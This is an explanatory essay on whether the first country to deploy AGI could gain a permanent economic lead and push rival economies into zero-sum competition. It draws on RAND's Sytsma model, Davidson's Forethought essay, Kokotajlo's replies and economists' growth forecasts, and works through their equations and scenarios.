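# How the pursuit of decisive economic advantage from AGI could make rivalry among leading economies zero-sum

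## What a decisive economic advantage is, and when rivalry is zero-sum

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the economically valuable work that humans can do. Some economists and strategists think that the first country to build it and use it across its economy could gain a lead that rivals never close. Others expect such a lead to fade, as Britain's early monopoly of industrial machinery did. A government that expects the lead to be permanent has a reason to fight over who gets it, even if AGI would make every country richer.

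The main rivals are the United States and China, which are "openly competing for global leadership in AGI", according to the *AGI Memo* (2025) from SCSP, an American policy group that wants the United States to stay ahead. Which has the larger economy depends on the measure. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, China produced 19.6 percent of world output in 2025, the United States 14.6 percent, the euro area 11.4, India 8.2 and Japan 3.3, according to the *World Economic Outlook* (2026) from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). At market exchange rates, the American economy is larger. The IMF's October forecasts for 2026, as relayed in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), put American output at 32.6 trillion dollars and Chinese output at 21.6 trillion, or about 25 and 17 percent of the world total. Output per person is much higher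 in the United States on either measure, and is about three times China's at purchasing power parity, based on the IMF's shares of output and population. Two-thirds of world output at purchasing power parity comes from neither country, so other economies could also do much to affect the result.

### From a head start to a widening gap

A first-mover advantage is a head start in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure, which may or may not last. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a far greater lead in technology and other resources, one large enough to allow "complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, proposed the term in its title for an advantage between these two.

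Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which the leader's gains feed further gains and the gap widens until, short of a large outside shock, no policy realistically open to the follower could close it in time to matter. The widening has to come from inside the economy. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use brings in data and income, and the income pays for more computing capacity. As the gap grows, the leader has more options and the follower has fewer, with less and less to invest relative to its rival.

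The size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it will grow. A country that starts 80 percent ahead of its rival, but whose lead halves every five years, will be 20 percent ahead after ten years. A country that starts 10 percent ahead, but whose lead doubles every five years, will be 40 percent ahead by then.

"Widening" here means that the ratio between the two economies grows. If both economies double, the difference between them in dollars doubles too, but the ratio stays the same. Sytsma tracks the ratio of the two sides' income per person, which changes in proportion to the ratio of their total output as long as their populations hold steady.

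It also matters whether a country leads in models, in their use, or in infrastructure. In a shorter account for general readers, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that a follower can close the gap in models without closing the gap in their use, let alone in infrastructure. A country may have an excellent model but too few data centres to run it for everyone who wants it. Sytsma is responding to the many people who concluded that the race was evening out after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, because the model appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost.

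How much AGI could speed up economic growth depends partly on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh require AI that can perform every task humans can. As long as some necessary work still needs people, the supply of people limits how fast output can grow. Under the stricter definition, machines can do all the work, so a country can add to its workforce by building more of them. Sytsma uses the stricter definition in the main model but finds in an appendix that relaxing it does not necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage.

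The idea took about twelve years to reach this form. It began as a picture of a single AI project gaining a large lead over the rest of the world through an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Critics replied that technology rarely advances in jumps, and that many projects progressing side by side, trading with and stealing from one another, would keep each other in check. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted gradual progress but argued that one project could still gain a decisive advantage. If a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, and AI makes history run ten to a hundred times faster, then a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He put the chance of a single project gaining that ability at 30 percent or more. He later wrote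 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, "My original argument was wrong." When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead, and it will not have them if most new ideas are public. The same review quotes Paul Christiano, whom the sceptics often cited, as agreeing that a major world power, unlike a company, might well pull ahead. Tom Davidson turned to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asking whether the leader in AI could reach a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without aggression. Sytsma's February 2026 report added a formal model of two competing blocs, in which an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage.

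Sytsma's report is inconsistent about how permanent the advantage would be. Its preface describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" once the feedback takes hold, but its conclusion says it does not claim permanence and allows that regimes can shift and that rivals can, in principle, contest the lead. The preface's version is more likely to alarm a government, but the conclusion's version fits the formal definition better, since the definition only rules out recovery within the period that matters for strategy and makes an exception for large shocks.

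Sytsma is clearer about power, and treats a decisive economic advantage as a capacity for dominance, "distinct from the political intent to exercise it". The model does not imply that the leader could coerce anyone. Whether a lead in income turns into military or political power depends on institutions, deterrence and choice, and Sytsma takes no position on the outcome. This is a reasonable limit for an economic model, but it would not reassure a follower much. Intentions can change with an election or a succession, so a government planning ten years ahead has little to base its plans on except its rival's capacity.

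### Growing richer and losing ground

A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. It is positive-sum when both sides can gain at once, as they usually do in trade. Scholars of international relations similarly distinguish a state's absolute gains (how much better off it becomes) from its relative gains (how much more it gains than its rival).

Suppose two economies, A and B, start with outputs of 100 and 80. AGI arrives, and they grow to 150 and 96. Both are richer, but B's share of their combined output has fallen from 44 to 39 percent, and A has gained the five points that B lost. B would have had to reach 120 to keep its share.

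Output is therefore positive-sum, while shares of it are always zero-sum because they have to add up to 100 percent. This need not lead to conflict. The United States kept getting richer while Japan and then China were catching up with it. The important change comes when states start to play for shares, which means choosing policies for their effect on how output is divided and accepting a smaller total in return. The last two rows of the table add an invented example of such a policy for each side.

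| | A's output | B's output | Total | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 100 | 80 | 180 | 44% |
| Both grow freely | 150 | 96 | 246 | 39% |
| A withholds its AI from B | 140 | 80 | 220 | 36% |
| B disrupts A's growth | 110 | 88 | 198 | 44% |

When A withholds its AI, it loses export income and ends with 140 instead of 150, but its share rises from 61 to 64 percent. Forethought describes the same choice in the real world, where blocking sales of American AI abroad would lower US output but raise the country's share of future world output. When B disrupts A, for example by sabotage or by cutting off materials that A's data centres need, B regains its old share but ends up poorer than if it had left A alone, and the two economies together lose 48.

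A government that cared only about its people's income would do neither of these things, while one that cared only about its share would be willing to do either. Zero-sum dynamics are the second kind of behavior, in which states treat a rival's gain as their own loss even when both could gain. AGI's potential to enrich both countries is the same in every row after the first, so the differences in what they actually get come from their governments' choices.

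With more than two economies, the shares of all countries still add up to 100 percent, but the United States and China could both increase theirs at the expense of Europe, India and Japan. Their contest over shares is therefore also a problem for countries that have no part in it.

If leads tend to erode, B has little reason to care about losing five percentage points of the total. It can accept its output of 96, copy what A has learned and wait. But suppose the same growth repeats, with A expanding by half and B by a fifth in each period. After ten periods, B produces about 495, more than six times what it started with, but A produces nearly 5,800 and B's share of the total is 8 percent. Even this case is mild, because the difference in growth rates stays constant, whereas it would increase in the diverging competition that Sytsma models.

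So the fall from 44 to 39 percent could be temporary or the start of a long decline, and B has to respond before it knows which. Even the long decline leaves B's people six times richer than before. B's government might still mind, depending on what it fears A might do with nearly twelve times B's resources. Theorists disagree about how heavily states weigh such fears against prosperity.

### The chain from belief to lost cooperation

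The worry that AGI will set leading economies against each other rests on a chain of four steps:

1. Governments come to believe that the lead in AGI will be permanent.
2. They begin to compete for shares of output and power, even at some cost to their own growth.
3. To win or protect those shares, they deny rivals the inputs and knowledge that AGI requires, such as advanced chips and research results.
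4. They lose the ability to cooperate on AGI, including where cooperation would have served them both.

The chain starts from a belief, which need not be true. Sytsma warns that a government that misjudges the kind of competition it is in may overreact to a lead that would have faded anyway. Some evidence links the belief to the conduct. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who saw AGI as granting a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. This is weak support for the first link, because participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of being wrong, and people who already favour aggressive policies may simply be readier to believe in first-mover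 advantages. Still, belief in a first-mover advantage accompanied calls for drastic measures, even though such an advantage is much weaker than a permanent lead.

In Sytsma's simulations, a follower's countermeasures work much better while the gap with the leader is small. If officials accept that result, they have a reason to act when they suspect the lead will be permanent, rather than wait until they know.

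The later links can fail too. States that believe a lead would be permanent will compete for shares only if they mind coming second while getting richer. Denial requires a government to hold back its own companies, which want to sell. Forethought doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this across the board, though it considers existing export controls on AI chips a start. Denial also doesn't have to end all cooperation, since two states that refuse to sell each other chips can still agree on what to do about an accident.

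Agreements about AGI itself look more fragile. An agreement to limit it would probably need inspections, and inspectors would see some of the knowledge each side is trying to keep from the other. A state competing for a larger share than its rival also has a reason to reject any deal from which the rival gains more, even if the deal would leave both better off.

Denying rivals the technology may also strengthen the belief that motivates it, namely that the lead will last. Leads have tended to erode because followers could buy, copy or steal what the leader had. A follower that can no longer do so has more reason to think the gap will not close. Governments that wrongly believed the lead was permanent when they began to compete for shares could make it permanent by restricting the spread of the technology.

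## The case that one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought sets out the economic argument that a country leading in AGI could make its lead permanent by restricting the technology's spread. If AGI makes economies grow faster the larger they get, the country that starts ahead could in principle produce more than 99 percent of world output. Davidson thinks the United States or China probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a determined effort to keep its technology from others. He describes the essay as speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

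In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, by about the same percentage each year. If every country grows at the same rate, each country's share of world output stays fixed. For example, if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow by 3 percent a year, the ratio will be the same in a century.

Shares do not stay fixed when growth speeds up with size. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbola:

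Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

If an economy's growth rate always equals a constant k times its current output, an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Output at time t is then Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output. With k = 1, a leader that starts at 1 produces 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 at t = 0.9, while a follower that starts at 0.5 produces 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.91.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Follower's share |
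|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 | 1% |

By t = 0.99 the follower's output and growth rate have both almost doubled, while the leader's output has grown a hundredfold. At t = 1 the formula gives the leader infinite output, which no real economy can have, so the curve can only describe growth before some physical limit slows it.

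The follower is on the same path as the leader, one unit of time behind, so it reaches the leader's starting output at t = 1. The delay stays the same, but the leader grows more and more within it. Davidson makes the same calculation with realistic numbers. A leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years (about 41 percent growth a year), the leader's economy doubles seven times in 14 years and becomes 128 times as large as the follower's. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology the doubling time could fall to weeks.

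One country can outgrow the rest in this way only if each country's growth depends on its own output. If a new technology raised every country's growth rate from 3 to 30 percent on the same day, the world would get rich very quickly, but each country's share of world output would stay the same. Most objections to Davidson's argument challenge this condition, because countries also grow by buying from each other and copying each other.

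### Why AGI might make growth speed up

If AGI could do both mental and physical work, output would pay for more artificial labour, which would in turn produce more output. Trammell and Korinek, who review economic models of a world where machines do essentially all the work, find that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research as well would speed up this change, but automating research alone might not bring it about.

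Davidson's argument depends on the growth rate itself continuing to rise, which requires the machines to get better as well as more numerous. If machines in two countries copied themselves at a steady 30 percent a year, both economies would still grow exponentially, only faster, and their shares would stay the same.

Whether they would improve fast enough depends on whether feedback can overcome the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback. Advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two together outweigh these diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation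 elsewhere led within six years to a singularity, the point where the model's growth becomes infinite.

The six-year figure is only as reliable as the feedback estimates used in the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar condition for self-sustaining acceleration and lists measuring it, including the economic feedback, as a task for future research. The theory therefore shows what conditions would make growth explode, but economists have not yet established whether they hold.

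### Why most economists expect slower growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and the general public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent annual growth, somewhat above official projections. Even in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050.

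The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the economists' reasons. Earlier technologies such as electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Ageing populations and trade wars would offset some of the gains, and no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. Even at 7 percent, output would take ten years to double, five times as long as in Davidson's example.

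Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the most precise account of why growth might disappoint. They treat production as a chain of tasks that all have to get done, so that output depends heavily on the slowest ones, which they call weak links. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

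(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of the economy, and with σ at 0.3, the value they use in their simulations, making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 18 percent. Everyone would still be waiting for the builders and the nurses.

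These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. When Jones and Tonetti let automation spread and speed up research, growth accelerates, but slowly. If AI continues the pattern of past automation in American business, growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every essential task. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) similarly concludes that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

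Under the strict definition of AGI, no weak links remain, and the disagreement is about how long it will take to reach AGI and build enough of the machines. Under the looser definition, Jones and Tonetti's argument applies in full, and a country could have AGI without growing much faster than it does now.

People who work in AI tend to expect much more. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written of 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas, both economists, accept that AI capabilities are exploding but think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent is a better guess. The two groups have argued for several years without getting closer. Asterisk Magazine's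 *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that their starting beliefs may divide them more than their views on AI do. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from what they thought highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from how soon they expected it.

The economists' forecasts do not refute Davidson, because he gives no date. Moll and Imas say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100, and growth that accelerates slowly for forty years can still become explosive. According to Karger and colleagues' review of earlier work, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. But slow acceleration would weaken Davidson's argument by giving other countries decades to copy the leader.

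### The leader needs more than half of world output

Davidson raises four objections to his own argument, and the first is trade. His equation treats each country as if it grew entirely by its own efforts, but countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, tried to grow without trade, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. So the advantage belongs to the largest trading bloc, and a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else.

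Davidson doubts that the United States could trade its way from a quarter of world output to half. With only a quarter, it would fall behind without a deal, so it would be in a weak position to demand most of the gains. Countries can also split the gains so that each keeps the same share of world output, which looks fair to all of them. A century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

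A lead in AI might let one country produce more than the rest of the world combined. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The United States now produces a third as much as the rest of the world, and an eightfold rise in that ratio would give it a little over 70 percent of world output. The same calculation would raise China's share from about 20 percent today, by Davidson's estimate, to two-thirds.

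Britain's rise is weak evidence that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. It took four centuries, much of it before the industrial revolution, and started from a very small share of world output. Even at the end, Britain produced only 8 percent of the total. Its rise shows that a technological lead can multiply a country's share, but it is little help in judging whether a country can pass 50 percent, the level above which Davidson's argument begins to apply.

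An American-led bloc could reach a majority of world output sooner than the United States alone. Davidson puts the United States at about 25 percent, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. These add up to 50.5 percent, so the bloc needs nearly all of them to join. Without the European Union its share falls to about 35 percent, so Europe could decide whether the bloc is able to outgrow China and everyone else. The bloc also has a majority only at market exchange rates. On the IMF's purchasing-power figures, the United States, the euro area and Japan together produce only about 29 percent of world output. Market rates are the better guide to what a bloc can buy abroad, such as chips and machine tools, but purchasing-power figures are more useful for judging what it can build at home.

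The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the circuits. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of these machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterward, and could go on to outgrow the rest. Because the leader could survive a sudden break, it might not need one, and could instead negotiate terms that preserved its lead or withdraw from trade gradually.

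Davidson thinks a government might accept the loss of output from a break because it would be short-lived, but this is true only if growth is already very fast. An economy that has lost two-thirds of its output has to triple to recover, which takes about 1.6 doublings. If output doubles every week, recovery takes eleven days, and if it doubles every year, about nineteen months. At the 3.5 percent annual growth that economists expect even with rapid AI progress, recovery takes 32 years, and few governments would stay in power that long.

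The example also assumes that everyone loses the same share of their output. If the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses half, each is left with 20 percent of the original total and the leader no longer has a majority.

### The leader has to keep others from copying

Davidson finds the third objection, diffusion, the most convincing. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI seems easy to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Foreign customers who buy access to a model can also train their own on its answers, and those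 who buy a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

The leader's own companies would do much to spread AGI's economic gains to other countries. AGI would give the United States a vast supply of mental labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are elsewhere. Companies would earn the most by combining the two. Davidson describes American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build new kinds of robots. The first robots would then be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

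Each of these sales makes both companies richer, but it also teaches Germany something about the technology, and the American company has no reason to take that into account. To preserve the American lead, the US government would have to ban such sales or make the buyer's country pay for what it learned. Davidson thinks this would take very impressive coordination. A ban would also send customers to Chinese companies. He can imagine two situations in which a leading country would make the effort. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. More likely, the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries, extending their existing controls on chip exports, or China might lead a bloc of its own.

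On Davidson's account, a country that sells its technology freely gets rich but does not outgrow the rest of the world. To do that, it has to refuse profitable sales that would help others catch up. Zero-sum conduct is therefore a condition of decisive advantage as well as a reaction to it, because the lead becomes permanent only if the leader is already competing for shares of world output.

A government that only wanted its people to be as rich as possible over the next few decades would therefore never gain a decisive advantage in this way. Davidson allows that in the very long run, if world output eventually stops growing, a country with a larger share of it might end up richer. It might also end up poorer, because continued trade could have left the whole world with a higher level of output.

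Rivals can therefore also learn about a leader's intentions from its trade policy. As long as its companies sell their best AI abroad, followers have some reason to think they can keep up. When the sales stop, followers have to consider that the leader may be trying to outgrow them, even if it only wanted to keep the technology away from foreign armies. A government that has been refused trade may find it hard to accept Davidson's view that a country can become dominant this way without aggression.

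Kokotajlo, whose work on leads in AI preceded Davidson's, disagrees about how quickly technology would spread to other countries. In a reply to Davidson's essay, he argued that people copy technology at human speed. If a country's AI is driving progress at a hundred times the normal rate, a new product will be obsolete by the time foreign engineers have spent months or years learning to make it. Secrets would also be safer, because AI systems would do the work and no human spy could join them. Kokotajlo concluded that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an intelligence explosion, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

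Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since the copier starts with clues. He was assuming that followers would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was assuming they would have none that could compete. Kokotajlo agreed that diffusion might almost keep pace if other countries had comparable AI workers. Davidson agreed that a lead of six months during a very fast intelligence explosion could leave followers unable to copy in time. But he expected the explosion in software to eventually reach a limit, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's and could still recover if the leader had not yet built most of the new factories and robots.

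How quickly machines can build more machines therefore matters a lot. Davidson considers a company that has sole access to the best AI for nine months and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion worldwide. To overtake the world total in that time, the company's capital would have to double every month, but Davidson estimates one doubling a year just after AGI. He later decided that the comparison should start further into the intelligence explosion, when the technology would be better, and now thinks a company's success is more plausible, though still unlikely. A company does have one advantage over a country, because it can simply decide not to sell.

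If Kokotajlo is right, the leader has less need to restrict trade, because followers could buy its products without learning to make them in time to catch up. He still expects the leader to keep its best AI for itself, sell the second best, and look for ways to slow its rivals down, though withholding technology would be much easier in his scenario.

### Allies who might be next

The fourth objection is that a winning bloc could itself split, with some members outgrowing the rest. Davidson imagines a hundred people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine. Nothing then stops twenty-six of the winners from doing the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that prevents anyone from outgrowing the others.

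Davidson has four replies. The members might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that no smaller group within the bloc could use to unite against the others. AI might let them make promises they could not break. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop parts of it from breaking away. He finds the replies about ideology and government the most persuasive.

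The reply about government does not help the American-led bloc, because its members are separate countries. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces 25% of world output, just under half of the bloc's 50.5%. With a small gain, it could outgrow its own allies next. Europe and Japan would have to trust it never to do so, which is a lot to ask, and the bloc needs them for its majority. They have other options, such as trading with both sides, and if enough members took one, neither the United States nor China would lead a bloc large enough to outgrow the rest.

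### The contest for unclaimed resources

Davidson also argues that a country could outgrow the world even if growth does not speed up, by taking resources that nobody owns yet. The largest of these is sunlight in space, since only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If raw materials did not run short, an economy that captured all of the Sun's energy might produce a billion times as much as one confined to this planet.

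This would create dominance only if the contest were winner-take-all. A country with 60 percent of world output might get 60 percent of the solar system, leaving everyone's share unchanged. Other countries would have good reason to insist on their share, because a rival that held everything could dominate them. But the first country to arrive might be able to claim far more than its share, or might persuade the others not to resist by promising to respect their sovereignty. Davidson considers a winner-take-all contest plausible but leaves the question open.

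Even dividing the solar system in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leader produces 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead, and it takes 90 percent of the solar system. When it eventually runs out of things to invent, the others will catch up in technology but still have only a tenth of the resources. A follower that expected this would have to act before the division, while its share was still worth defending.

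Countries would be competing for a fixed supply of solar energy, so any part of the best orbit that one country fills with solar panels is unavailable to the others. Hardly anyone would need to lose in absolute terms, though, because one percent of the Sun's energy is ten million times what reaches the Earth. A country could accept one percent if it cared only about being rich, but not if it feared what its neighbour might do with the other 99 percent.

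It is also uncertain whether a country that outgrew the rest of the world could dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence, while it holds, keeps even technologically powerful states from imposing their will on weaker ones. Replying to Davidson, he pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. The same would apply between the United States and China, unless the leader's technology eventually allowed it to disable the other's nuclear forces.

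## A model of when a temporary lead becomes permanent

In Davidson's account, the leader pulls away only if its growth compounds faster than its technology spreads to others. Sytsma models both forces in one set of equations, in which a leading bloc and a following bloc compete after AGI has arrived. The leader starts between three months and two years ahead. The gap then either closes or keeps widening, depending on how strongly a lead in one area increases the lead in others.

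### Three gaps that feed each other

Sytsma compares the blocs in three areas. Technology (x) is how much each unit of labour produces, whether a human or an AI system does the work. Deployment (z) is how much labour a bloc has per person, including its AI systems. For example, if an AI worker does as much as a person, a leader with three AI workers for every human has four workers per person, while a follower with one has two. Hardware (h) is the capacity to run AI systems, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.

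Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. A gap of 0 means they are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 1.61 means five times and 4.61 means a hundred times. The gap in income per person is

Δy = 0.3·Δκ + 0.7·(Δx + Δz)

where Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital per person and 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good and its deployment 1.5 times as wide. Before either side has had time to invest, the leader's income is about 2.2 times the follower's. Once the leader has built the factories and offices that its extra labour can use, the ratio rises to 3. Sytsma runs the model with fast investment and with slow investment, and finds that slow investment delays a widening gap but does not stop it.

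Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

Change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·Δz

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(Δz − Δh)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, an outside push to each gap that later fades. The term with τ applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, meaning the leader wants to run more AI than its data centres can handle. In that case, only the AI it can run helps improve its technology.

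| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Rate at which the technology gap grows (+) or shrinks (−) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of past research; estimates of an intelligence explosion |
| λz | Rate at which the deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | Rate at which the hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
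| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up hardware building | 0.003 to 0.10 | Today's cloud spending up to wartime mobilisation |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

A negative λ represents everything that helps a follower catch up, such as copying, hiring and buying licences. If nothing else affects the gap, a λ of −0.14 halves it in about five years.

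### The deployment flywheel

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and the head start is over. The first two equations then reduce to

Change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz

Change in Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

If both λs are negative, each gap would shrink by itself, but each also props up the other. The technology gap widens when β·Δz is larger than the loss to catch-up, which happens when the ratio Δz/Δx is above |λx|/β. The deployment gap widens when ρ·Δx is larger than its own loss, which happens when the same ratio is below ρ/|λz|. Both can widen together only if there is room between these limits, so |λx|/β has to be smaller than ρ/|λz|. Multiplying out gives

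βρ > λx·λz

The left side is the strength of the feedback between use and improvement, and the right side is the strength of catch-up. When the left side is larger, the lead grows even though the follower copies constantly and there is nothing like an intelligence explosion.

If λx and λz are both −0.2, the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the gap closes, though at 10 percent a year instead of 20. If β and ρ are both 0.9, the left side is 0.81 and the gap widens. The two sides are equal when β and ρ are both 0.2.

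In the strong case, the logarithm of each gap between the blocs doubles about once a year, so the ratio between them is squared. A leader that is 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment would be 21 percent ahead in both after a year and have a hundred times the follower's income after about four and a half years. No economy could build data centres at that pace, so the model needs a hardware equation.

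### The hardware-reinvestment loop

When hardware is scarce, the leader's real advantage in deployment can be no larger than its advantage in hardware, so Δh replaces Δz in the technology equation and in the income gap. With fast investment, the equations become

Change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δh

Change in Δh = μ·Δx + (λh + μ)·Δh

These have the same form as the flywheel equations, with μ in place of ρ and λh + μ in place of λz. The same reasoning therefore gives

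βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here the leader's higher income pays for more hardware, the hardware runs more AI, and the experience of running it improves the technology, which raises income again. Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead, because a poorer follower cannot afford to build as much.

With λx and λh again at −0.2 and β at 0.9, a μ of 0.1 makes the left side 0.09 and the right side 0.02, so the gap widens, with its logarithm doubling about every four and a half years. If μ is 0.003, the left side is 0.0027 and the right side 0.039, so the gap closes. On Sytsma's scale, 0.003 corresponds to putting 0.3 percent of GDP a year into AI infrastructure, roughly what the world spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and 0.1 corresponds to 10 percent. The break-even value is about 0.036, so even with very strong learning from use, this loop widens the gap only if spending exceeds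 about 3.6 percent of GDP a year.

Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with named scenarios. The middle columns below apply the two conditions to the parameter values that Sytsma chose for each.

| Scenario | λx | Flywheel: βρ against λx·λz | Reinvestment: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Outcome over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.005 < 0.063 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Quick return to parity |
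| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.08 > 0.023 | 0.01 < 0.015 | Lasting but limited gap |
| Deployment flywheel | −0.20 | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Gap keeps widening |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | Always met | Always met | Gap widens fast |

In the stable-gap scenario, the flywheel is strong enough to widen the leader's lead, but hardware soon runs short, and the leader does not turn income into new capacity fast enough to keep the lead growing. A flywheel can therefore start a divergence, but a large divergence also requires the reinvestment loop.

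### When better AI builds better AI

A positive λx means that the technology gap is self-reinforcing, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. Since λz is always negative, a positive λx makes the right side of the flywheel condition negative. βρ cannot be below zero, so the condition is always met. The reinvestment condition is also met throughout the ranges used in the simulations. The gap therefore widens however weak the other feedbacks are.

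The highest value, 0.5, comes from a chain of assumptions. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that AI software improves as fast as if computing power doubled every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms, and that fully automating AI research might multiply this pace by three to six. Sytsma took a factor of four, which adds three times the original pace. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress counts towards technology in general and that a quarter of the extra progress stays with the leader instead of spreading. The result is 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5. Sytsma cites evidence for the half but none for the quarter. Estimates of the speed-up are also uncertain, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* warns that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence its own.

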